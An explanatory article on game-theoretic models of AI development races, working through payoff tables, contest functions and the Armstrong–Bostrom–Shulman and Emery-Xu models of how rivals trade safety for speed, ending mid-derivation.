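# Game-theoretic models of AI races that trade safety for speed

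## What a race model contains

A race model of AI development is a mathematical game in which rival developers, either companies or states, choose how much safety to give up to finish first. The models differ in many details, but in all of them a developer can move faster by skipping precautions, whoever finishes first takes most of the gain, and a disaster caused by skipped precautions usually harms others besides the winner. The modeller works out what each developer would choose if it cared only about its own payoff, and how likely those choices make a disaster.

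These models began with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. Economists, philosophers and evolutionary game theorists have since built many variants. Whether to slow down has become a practical question. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms soon backed the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh identify one obstacle, a firm's fear that its competitors would keep going at full speed while it held back.

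### The parts

A race model must specify who the players are, what they can choose, what determines the winner, what each outcome is worth, who suffers if a disaster occurs, and what each player knows.

The players are most often two or three companies, or two states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, acknowledge that the world has more than two powers but model only two because so few have the necessary chips and talent. Each player usually chooses some form of safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Armstrong and colleagues let a team pick any value in between. Roussel and colleagues allow only two values: a pause at s = 1 and a race at s = 0.85, which represents a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. In other models, the players choose their speed instead. Fudenberg and Koh let a firm speed up, slow down or stop at any moment,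 while Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has each lab fix the share of its computing power that goes to research.

The rule for winning combines these choices with each player's capability, meaning its skill or resources before any gain from skipping precautions, into a score. In the simplest models the player with the highest score wins, while in others a lead only improves the odds. Payoffs assign values to a player's own safe win, a rival's safe win and a disaster. The value of a rival's win matters because a developer who would be almost as happy to see the other side succeed has little reason to hurry. Players may know everyone's capability, only their own, or not even that. In models that unfold over time, they may or may not see each other's progress.

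### Two developers, four outcomes

In a simple race model, two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each can be careful (s = 1) or fast (s = 0.8), where s is the probability that a developer causes no disaster if it wins. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one wins 90 percent of the time. Losing is worth nothing, and if the winner causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize.

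Suppose one developer is fast and the other careful. The fast one wins safely with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so its choice is worth 72 on average, and the careful one gets 10. If both are fast, each wins safely with probability 0.5 × 0.8, which is worth 40. The row developer's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 50, 50 | 10, 72 |
| **Fast** | 72, 10 | 40, 40 |

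A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, holding the other's choice fixed. Against a careful rival, fast gives 72 and careful gives 50. Against a fast rival, fast gives 40 and careful gives 10. So fast is the best response to either. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, provided players may choose at random among their options. This game has exactly one, in which both developers are fast. Each gets 40, and the disaster risk, the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, is 20 percent. If both were careful, each would get 50 and the risk would be zero.

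If both developers are careful and one then stops being careful, that developer gains 22 and its rival loses 40. Their combined expected payoff falls from 100 to 82 because there is now an 18 percent chance that both lose a prize worth 100. Economists call a cost that one party's choice imposes on another an externality, and the party choosing has no reason to count it. Gan isolates the part of this externality that concerns danger alone. In a race among N similar labs, each lab bears only one Nth of the hazard (the monthly rate at which disaster arrives) that its own speed adds.

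### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

The game in the table is a prisoner's dilemma, which is defined by the order of its payoffs. A player does best by defecting (here, going fast) while the other cooperates, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the first experiment with such a game in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects under interrogation.

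If the disaster is worse, each developer might lose 200 in addition to the prize. When one developer is fast, the chance of disaster is 18 percent, so each developer loses a further 36 on average. When both are fast, the chance is 20 percent and each loses a further 40 on average.

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 50, 50 | −26, 36 |
| **Fast** | 36, −26 | 0, 0 |

Careful is now the best response to a careful rival, since a payoff of 50 beats 36. Fast is still the best response to a fast rival, since 0 beats −26. The game therefore has one equilibrium where both developers are careful and another where both are fast, and both developers prefer the careful one. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though each could leave and catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the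 same structure a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*.

Fast remains the best reply to fast, even when the loss from disaster is so large, because a careful developer facing a fast one wins only one time in ten. Being careful lowers the chance of disaster from 20 to 18 percent but gives up 30 points of expected prize. With these numbers, the game is a stag hunt when the loss from disaster is between about 122 and 1,500. Below that range it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it careful is the best response to either choice.

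The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma an agreement to be careful does not hold by itself, because each side gains by breaking it even when sure that the other will keep it. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty. In a stag hunt each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman point out that a credible promise of the form "I will hold back if you do" is then enough. (Which of the two games rival states are playing is a matter of dispute.)

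Developers may still not trust each other enough to be careful. In the second table, a developer who thinks its rival equally likely to be careful or fast expects 12 from being careful and 18 from being fast, so it goes fast. It must be more than 65 percent sure that its rival will be careful before being careful gives it the higher expected payoff. Skyrms (2001) makes the same point in *The Stag Hunt*, with payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. A cautious player with no idea what the other will do hunts hare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns against reading anything into the numbers in such tables beyond their order. The order is enough to tell the two games apart, but the amount of trust players need also depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

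Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and supposes that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another. Two players who each cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on, earn an average total of 7.5 each. A constant defector earns 7 against such a player, and two constant defectors earn 5 each. The prospect of future rounds therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. This may not apply to a race whose first finisher settles everything, because there may be no next round.

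### Who pays for the disaster

In the second table, the disaster strikes both developers, whoever caused it. In other models, it strikes only the developer who caused it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), a participant who develops unsafely builds up a risk of a setback, which can hit only that participant, and only after they win or tie the race. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play under the same rule.

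Whether developers share the loss from a disaster can determine whether they race. Suppose the loss is 400 and a developer faces a fast rival. If each developer bears only the loss from its own accidents, being careful yields 10 and being fast yields 0. Being careful is also better against a careful rival, so the race disappears. If both developers share the loss, being careful yields −62 and being fast yields −40, because a careful developer still bears the loss from its rival's accident and also gives up most of its chance at the prize.

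In the extreme case where the fast developer was certain to beat the careful one, the risk of disaster against a fast rival would be 20 percent whether the other developer was fast or careful, so the cost of disaster would not affect that developer's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a result of this kind. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically and cancels, so its size does not affect whether a player waits or deploys.

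"Shared" here means shared among the players. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and in Gan's it destroys every lab's stake, but neither model includes losses to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about those losses would find restraint easier.

### How a lead becomes a win

The nine-in-ten chance in the tables was an assumption. Modellers often derive such a number from a contest function, which Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, define as a formula that turns the contestants' efforts into probabilities of winning and losing. Economists use them for lobbying, lawsuits, wars and sport. In the most common form, player 1, with effort x₁, beats player 2, with effort x₂, with probability

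x₁ᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ)

The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is, meaning how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. Suppose skipping precautions triples a developer's speed, so the efforts are 3 and 1. With m = 2, as in the tables, the faster developer wins with probability 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent. With m = 1 it wins 75 percent of the time, and with m = 0.5 only 63 percent. At m = 0 each developer has an even chance, and as m grows without limit the faster developer's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

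In the first table, where the only loss from the disaster is the prize, going fast against a careful rival was worth 72 at m = 2. With these chances, it is worth 60 at m = 1 and about 51 at m = 0.5, while staying careful is worth 50. So luck in the race weakens the reason to cut corners, even though cutting corners is as quick and as dangerous as before.

The form of the function also affects whether a model allows complete mutual restraint. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) compares the ratio form above with one in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the efforts. The ratio form rules out complete restraint by assumption, because if two rivals both made no effort, the smallest effort by one would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent. Under the difference form, both can stay at zero effort if the first unit adds little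 to the chance of winning. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 100 units of effort and the first unit adds about one percentage point, so the expected gain is no more than the effort spent. Gan uses a function related to the difference form, applied to the dates at which labs arrive.

### What the patent races left out

Economists modeled rivalry for a single prize long before anyone applied such models to AI. Fudenberg and Koh trace these models to papers by Loury, by Lee and Wilde, and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1979 and 1980, which related market structure to how much firms invest in research. In the following years, Harris and Vickers, among others, modeled firms that can observe each other's progress, and studied how laggards leapfrog leaders or become discouraged. These models are closely related to contest functions. According to *A note on contests with a constrained choice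 set of effort* (2018), Baye and Hoppe proved in 2003 that certain contests and patent races are strategically equivalent.

Fudenberg and Koh observe that none of these models included a risk of disaster that research creates for everyone. In a patent race, a firm that hurries harms its rival only by taking the prize. With the shared risk added, hurrying also endangers the rival's stake, including whatever it would have kept after coming second.

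### Conditional conclusions

A race model shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Anyone who rejects the conclusion that two self-interested developers will both go fast therefore has to reject at least one of the numbers behind the first table: the 90 percent, the 20 percent, or the zero for coming second.

Roussel and colleagues stress that an equilibrium identifies which outcomes are stable, not what the other player will do. When there are two equilibria, as in the stag hunt, the payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs. People also depart from equilibrium play. Flood and Dresher's two volunteers sometimes cooperated when they played a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, although the equilibrium prescribes defecting every time.

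Some numbers in race models are assumptions, not measurements. Gan's main scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The figure comes from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the inputs a scenario, not estimates. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. The model therefore cannot be evidence that labs race that hard. Gan uses it to divide the assumed speed among its causes.

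The models are most useful where their authors disagree. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that no disaster is large enough to change the decision to deploy, while Roussel and colleagues find that a sufficiently severe one makes pausing a state's best choice. Both derivations can be valid. In Roussel and colleagues' game, a state well ahead can pause and still win, so its restraint lowers the risk. If a rival will deploy regardless and bring the same risk, restraint does not reduce it. The disagreement is about how often a careful developer still finishes first.

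## The 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race to build the first true AI, though Armstrong and colleagues say the model also fits other technology races where the winner gains a large advantage. They suppose that the first true AI will be powerful enough to transform the world, so every team badly wants to build it first. They assume that a disaster becomes more likely as the winning team skimps on precautions, without specifying how it would happen, and then work out how far teams will skimp.

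### The set-up

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. Every value in that range is equally likely, and one team's number has no bearing on another's. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions count, since nobody else finishes.

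The safety level is therefore both the winner's chance of avoiding disaster and the number of points a team gives up in the race. A team that drops every precaution gains one point and, if it wins, is certain to cause a disaster. Differences in capability can be as large as µ points, so µ measures the weight of capability. At µ = 0.1, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by cutting its safety level by a little over 0.1. At µ = 6, dropping every precaution makes up only a sixth of the largest possible gap.

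A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The enmity e runs from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The same payoffs can describe a disaster that kills no one. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a complete ban on the technology after an accident would also leave every firm with nothing.

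If two teams are equally careful, winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so a team gains es by coming first. All three derivations below depend on this gain, and they differ only in what the teams know.

### When nobody knows any capability

Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one team considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its score would rise by ε. Because capabilities are spread evenly over a range of width µ, its chance of winning would rise by ε/µ, however many teams there are. Winning instead of losing is worth es to the team, so the expected gain is ε × es/µ.

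The loss comes in the cases where the team would have won anyway. That happens one time in n, and its chance of success is then lower by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is above 1

Since all teams choose the same s, the disaster risk is 1 − µ/(en), and it falls to zero once µ reaches en.

The number of teams affects a team's incentives only through the loss it risks by being reckless. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so its own recklessness puts it at risk only a fifth of the time, while a small step forward gives it as large an advantage as with fewer teams. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compares the situation to a tragedy of the commons with a winner-takes-all prize added.

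Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team does not know its own capability was close to the actual state of AI research when they wrote. Organisations knew what money and people they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

### When each team knows only its own

A team that knows its capability x can choose its safety level based on x, so an equilibrium is now a rule s(x). Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team ends up with a higher score, because otherwise it would do better to destroy some of its capability. The most capable team therefore always wins.

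The derivation is easiest with two teams. A team with capability x wins with probability x/µ, the chance that its rival drew a lower number. If it lowers its safety by ε, it loses ε × x/µ in expectation. The gain depends on the chance that this step overtakes the rival. More capable teams take more precautions, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do. A step of ε therefore overtakes a rival whose capability falls in a band ε/(1 − s′) wide, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, and the gain is ε × es/((1 − s′)µ). Setting the gain equal to the loss gives es = x(1 − s′). A rule of the form s = kx satisfies this when ek = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e).

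With n teams the same steps give

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if x is above en − e + 1

The quantity en − e + 1 is the capability at which a team stops cutting corners. Call it K. The disaster risk is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ is below K

(K/µ)ⁿ/(n + 1) if µ is K or more

In the second line, (K/µ)ⁿ is the probability that every team drew a capability below K. A disaster is possible only in that case, and the winner's average risk is then 1/(n + 1).

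### When everything is public

If all capabilities are known, the teams that matter are the leader and the one closest behind it. Let Δ be the gap between their capabilities. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the laggard must set its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It prefers to lose as long as es is no more than Δ. The leader can therefore afford

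s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is above e

and would lose the race if it were any more careful. What holds it there is the laggard's own choice. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a version of the model with luck in it and obtained both teams' choices as the limit in which luck disappears. The laggard settles on (1 − e)Δ/e, which brings its score exactly level with the leader's. It loses, but it is close enough to win if the leader relaxes.

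To get the disaster risk, Armstrong and colleagues average 1 − Δ/e over all the gaps that can occur. Small gaps are the most likely, and they become more so as teams are added, since the average gap is µ/(n + 1). The result is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is e or more

### The numbers

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, if neither team knows either team's capability, s = 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the risk is 25 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, K = 2 and the risk is 1 − (2 × 1.5)/(3 × 2) = 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 1 − 1.5/3 + 0.5³/(3 × 1.5²), or about 52 percent. The other rows come from the same formulas.

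| µ = 1.5 | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

These are averages over all the capabilities the teams might have, and individual races can differ widely from them. Suppose two teams with e = 1 have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25 percent. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses 0.6 and the risk is 40 percent. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team leads by 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk is 70 percent. If the capabilities are instead 1.4 and 0.3, the risk is 30 percent with private knowledge and zero with public knowledge, because the weaker team can't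 catch up even by dropping every precaution.

The race also makes the racers worse off. Bova and colleagues note that, before capabilities are known, each team has the same chance of winning, so its expected payoff follows from the average safety. With two teams and e = 1, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5 if both took full precautions. In the equilibria with µ = 1.5, each gets 0.375 when neither team knows any capabilities, 0.25 when each knows only its own, and 0.24 when both capabilities are public.

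The percentages should not be read as forecasts, because they depend on the assumption that taking no precautions makes disaster certain. If taking no precautions brought only a 50 percent chance of disaster, the 25 percent risk in the top row would double to 50 percent, because both teams would drop every precaution. Each point of safety a team gave up would lower its expected payoff by a quarter of a point instead of half a point, while the gain from moving ahead would still be at least a third of a point. Only the fear of disaster holds teams back in this model, so a less dangerous technology can lead to disaster more often.

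### Skill, enmity and the number of teams

In all three cases the disaster risk falls as µ rises, because skimping on safety gives less advantage when skill decides most races. When µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think µ depends mostly on the technology, so people can do little to change it except steer research toward approaches where taking risks brings little reward.

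Raising µ can also represent precautions that slow teams down less. If each unit of safety lowered a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. For two teams with e = 1, going from µ = 1.5 to µ = 3 reduces the risk from 25 percent to zero with no information, from 50 to 15 percent with private knowledge, and from 52 to 30 percent with public knowledge. So in this model, reducing how much precautions slow teams down always helps. However, teams choose only once, and they cannot use the speed they gain to go on to a more dangerous system.

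Less enmity (e) also lowers the risk in every case. To reduce it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Bova and colleagues use the model to study a pledge by firms to give away part of any enormous profits, which works by lowering the effective e. Later authors have kept enmity more faithfully than any other part of the model. Roussel and colleagues, for example, give a state a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W corresponds to e. Gan cites the 2016 paper for showing that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

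In the private-knowledge formula, the risk does not go to zero as enmity does, because K never falls below 1. With two teams and µ = 1.5, the risk approaches about 15 percent. A weak team that barely minds losing still worries that an even weaker and more reckless rival will win, so it cuts corners to prevent that, and the next team up does the same. With public knowledge, teams don't have this worry, and the risk does go to zero.

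Adding teams raises the risk when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and when all capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk only if µ is low. With this private knowledge and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33 to 58 percent at µ = 1.5, but lowers it from about 2.1 to 0.5 percent at µ = 6.

The formula shows why. With two teams, K is 1.5, so only teams in the bottom quarter of the capability range take any risk. The most capable team wins, so a disaster is possible only if both teams are in that quarter. This happens one time in 16, and the average risk is then one in three. With five teams, K is 3, so each team is twice as likely to cut corners, but a disaster is possible only if all five are in the bottom half, which happens one time in 32. The risk curves for two and five teams cross at a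 µ of about 3.8.

The effect depends on teams not knowing their rivals' capabilities. If the same teams at µ = 6 do know them, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 8 to 19 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge. Dividing teams could help only in special circumstances, and someone would have to make sure that the divided teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

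### More knowledge, more danger

In the model, disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. They describe it as an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from knowledge. The result has two parts, and one is better supported than the other.

The risk is never higher when no team knows any capability than it is in the other two cases. If each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team possible, with x = µ, chooses a safety level of µ/(en − e + 1). When e is no greater than 1, that is at most µ/(en), the level every team chooses when none knows any capability. Knowing its own capability therefore makes even the strongest possible team no more careful, and it makes all the others less careful. A weak team rarely wins, so its own recklessness rarely causes a disaster, and if it knows it is weak it cuts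 safety sharply. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut safety as well to stay ahead of it, and the pressure spreads up the whole range of capabilities.

Whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge depends on the model's parameters. At e = 1, the two risks are equal until µ reaches 1, and after that public knowledge is riskier. With two teams and µ = 6, for example, the risk is about 4 percent with private knowledge and 16 percent with public knowledge. With private knowledge, a disaster requires every team to be weak, and the probability of that shrinks like 1/µⁿ as µ grows. With public knowledge, a disaster requires only a close race between the top two teams, which can happen even when both are strong, so the risk shrinks only like 1/µ.

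When enmity is lower, public knowledge can be the safer of the two, as in the second row of the table, because a team that can see it is well behind and doesn't much mind losing has no reason to take risks. With two teams and e = 0.5, this holds up to a µ of about 1.67.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might share more knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it secret otherwise, although secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that the comparison between public and private knowledge changes when luck helps determine who wins.

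### The cliff

In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues list refinements they left out: fuzzy knowledge of capabilities, enmities that differ between teams, uncertainty about safety levels, and a process that unfolds over time. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, they write that the results point to ways of making AI safer "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis", a condition missing from the report's abstract.

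Critics have objected most to the assumption that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption because it leaves no room for luck in research. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post that grew out of work with Nuño Sempere, explains that the assumption lets a team just behind the leader go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a little safety. The post describes this as a cliff in the payoffs. A tiny loss of safety always brings a large gain, so some team always cuts safety.

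The post shows that, without the cliff and with two developers, a developer gains from cutting corners only if the proportional fall in its chance of a safe result, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is smaller than its enmity, the share of value it would lose if its rival won. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win and each has a 90 percent chance of a safe result. One could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent by letting its chance of a safe result fall to 85.5 percent. Its chance of winning would rise by a tenth and its chance of a safe result would fall by a twentieth, so the ratio is one half. The developer would be worse off with an enmity of 0.3 and slightly better off with an enmity of 0.6. In the 2016 model with public knowledge, the proportional rise in the laggard's chance of winning is infinite, so any enmity above zero is enough.

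A reader of the post added that coming second may still be worth a good deal, which also lowers the cliff, and concluded that more information between developers is probably not a problem in practice. That seems right about the result for public knowledge, which depends directly on the cliff, but less clearly right about the finding that ignorance is safest. When teams do not know each other's capabilities, a small cut in safety already brings only a small gain in the chance of winning, and the post says that this uncertainty has some of the same effect as luck. A team that learns it is weak still has less to lose than one that does not know its own capability.

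Smoothing the cliff also does not remove every reason to hurry. In one of the post's examples, a developer with no enmity faces a reckless rival. It could raise its chance of winning to one half by cutting its safety to the rival's level. The post's first answer to how far it should cut was wrong. A commenter's correction, which the poster accepted, is that the developer should start cutting if its current chance of winning is below one in four. The developer would cut safety because it worries that a more reckless rival will win, and the same worry keeps the risk above zero in the private-knowledge case.

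### Choosing only once

Each team in the model picks one safety level and keeps it to the end. It can't become alarmed halfway and slow down, or offer to slow down if a rival does. Bova and colleagues describe the model as a static game. Armstrong and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the end of a ratchet, in which each team lowers its safety a little, then a little more in response to the others, until none wants to go further. The mathematics covers only the equilibrium, not these steps.

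Letting teams choose repeatedly could make the race safer or more dangerous. Another commenter on the 2018 post suggested modelling AI as a game with hundreds of rounds, in which developers earn resources in proportion to what they invest in capabilities, and argued that most of the bad incentive comes from the steady reward for a slightly stronger system. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) has roughly this form. Teams go through a fixed number of development steps and, at each step, divide the income from their intermediate products according to speed, so faster teams earn more long before anyone finishes.

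In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed during the race, and continued racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria as long as the danger is neither very low nor very high. Nothing like mutual restraint is possible in the 2016 model, where a team that held back would only let another team win.

### What precautions cost

In the formula c − s, each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept this linear trade-off when they generalised the model. Real precautions probably vary a great deal in how much they slow a team down, and the results depend on where the ones that slow it most fall between no safety and full safety. If the last few precautions before full safety slow teams three times as much as the model assumes, teams that know no one's capabilities, including their own, will start to drop them once µ falls below 3en, whereas the formula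 predicts complete safety whenever µ is at least en. The model's predictions of zero risk are therefore its least reliable results.

A deeper objection is that safety may not be something a team subtracts from its speed. *Against racing to AGI* uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has a safety range, meaning the most capable system it could handle safely, and a capability frontier, meaning the most capable system it has. Safety research extends the range, and other research extends the frontier. Development is safe as long as the range stays ahead of the frontier, so a developer that slows down gives the range more time to grow. In the 2016 model, by contrast, a team that takes twice as long with the same precautions is no safer.

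Precautions may even help a developer win. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that users do not always choose the smartest system, because they also care about cost, speed, style and reliability. To the extent that safety work also makes a system reliable, it would raise a team's score instead of lowering it, and no team would want to skip it. But this applies only to precautions that users can notice. The model is about tests for rare catastrophes, which delay a product and give customers nothing they can see. The objection is therefore a better reason to think that µ is higher than it looks than to drop the trade-off.

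### Whose enmity counts

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity e toward every other. If enmities can differ, the leader's safety level in the public case depends on the laggard's enmity, because Δ/e is the level at which the laggard stops wanting to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 against a rival with an enmity of 1, but can take full precautions against a rival with an enmity of 0.3. The leader's own enmity doesn't affect the risk it takes, which suggests that efforts to build trust do most good when they reach whoever is in second place.

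Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that enmity can be high either because two states are bitter rivals or because the technology would give its owner a large advantage over everyone else. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to sacrifice much safety to be first with a new model of tank, because it would give the winner only a small advantage.

### Whether there is a finish line

The model assumes that somebody wins the race at a definite moment. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, deny that AI competition has such a moment. They are criticizing talk of a race between the United States and China, not any formal model, but much of their argument applies to this one. They argue that military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities with no endpoint, that a lead brings only temporary rewards, and that knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without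 revealing its methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. The release had shown competitors that the approach worked. Leads in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades, but Arbel and Tokson attribute those leads to industrial capacity and know-how that are hard to copy.

In the model's terms, most of this means that e is small, because the loser soon has what the winner has. With two teams, µ = 1.5 and public knowledge, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 reduces the risk from 52 percent to about 7 percent, even though the race still has a finish line.

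But leaks also shrink the leader's margin, which makes the leader less safe. The leader's safety is Δ/e, the margin divided by the enmity, so if leaks halve both, it stays the same. Arbel and Tokson note that AI companies trade places on the leaderboards every month, and take this as evidence that no lead is worth much. In the 2016 model with public knowledge, the closest races are the most dangerous.

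The strongest argument that an AI race has a real finish line is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system good enough to improve itself pulls further and further ahead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns, and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity, where the leader in software may not be ahead. If they are wrong, losing the race would be close to permanent, and Armstrong and colleagues' starting assumption would hold.

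Teams act on what they believe about the prize, though, so the e in the formulas is the enmity they perceive. Arbel and Tokson quote US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Someone who holds that view has high enmity in the model's sense, whether or not there is a finish line. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race can create one. In the model's terms, the danger is that rivals who are close in capability, and know it, will choose almost no safety if they wrongly believe that second place is worth nothing.

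## What rivals know about each other when luck matters

In the 2016 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed only that assumption, so a higher score improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. They kept the rest for a race between two states: capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to µ, a state's score is its capability minus its safety, the payoffs are the same, and a disaster strikes both sides. They had in mind dangerous military technologies in general, including AI and biological weapons.

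### A contest with luck

If the two states have scores k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. This is the logistic contest function, and only the difference between the scores affects it. A state that is 0.25 points ahead wins 50 percent of the time at m = 0, 73 percent at m = 4 and 99 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the rule turns into that of the 2016 model. Roussel and colleagues later used the same function for their race between two powers, with a parameter for technological uncertainty that works as the inverse of m.

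Decisiveness, m, depends on how well people understand how to build the technology. An early version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), suggests that m is high if advanced AI comes from running known methods on more and more computing power, because more resources then reliably mean more progress. If it needs a new idea, m is low. In a forum summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager illustrate luck with graphite, which slows neutrons in a reactor. Soviet scientists, who were behind in the race for the bomb, had already discovered this but failed to apply it, and Enrico Fermi was the first to use it.

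### Three equilibria

Suppose a state has a chance p of winning and lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε × mp(1 − p), which is largest when the race is even. Winning instead of losing is worth s₁ − (1 − e)s₂ to it, where s₁ is its own safety level, s₂ is its rival's and e is enmity. The cost is ε × p, because its own safety matters only if it wins. The gain and the cost are equal when

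s₁ − (1 − e)s₂ = 1/(m(1 − p))

If all capabilities are public, the equilibrium is the pair of safety levels at which this holds for both states, unless one of them has already reached full safety. Two equally capable rivals each win half the time, so both choose s = 2/(me). If their capabilities differ, the equations must be solved numerically.

As m grows, the outcome approaches the 2016 result. The right-hand side of the laggard's equation shrinks to zero, so the laggard's safety level approaches (1 − e) times the leader's. The two scores also become equal, so the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, where Δ is the gap in capability.

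If neither state knows any capability, both choose

s = µ/(2e[F(µ) − F(0)]), or 1 if that is above 1

Here F(c) is the probability that a state's capability plus the net luck of the race is below c. Without luck, the bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to the 2016 one for two teams. Luck pushes some outcomes outside the range from 0 to µ, which makes the bracket smaller and the states safer. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the safety level is 0.8 without luck, about 0.89 at m = 10, and 1 once m falls below about 4.8.

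If each state knows only its own capability x, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the rule

s(x) = ∫F(c)ᵉdc / F(x)ᵉ, or 1 if that is above 1

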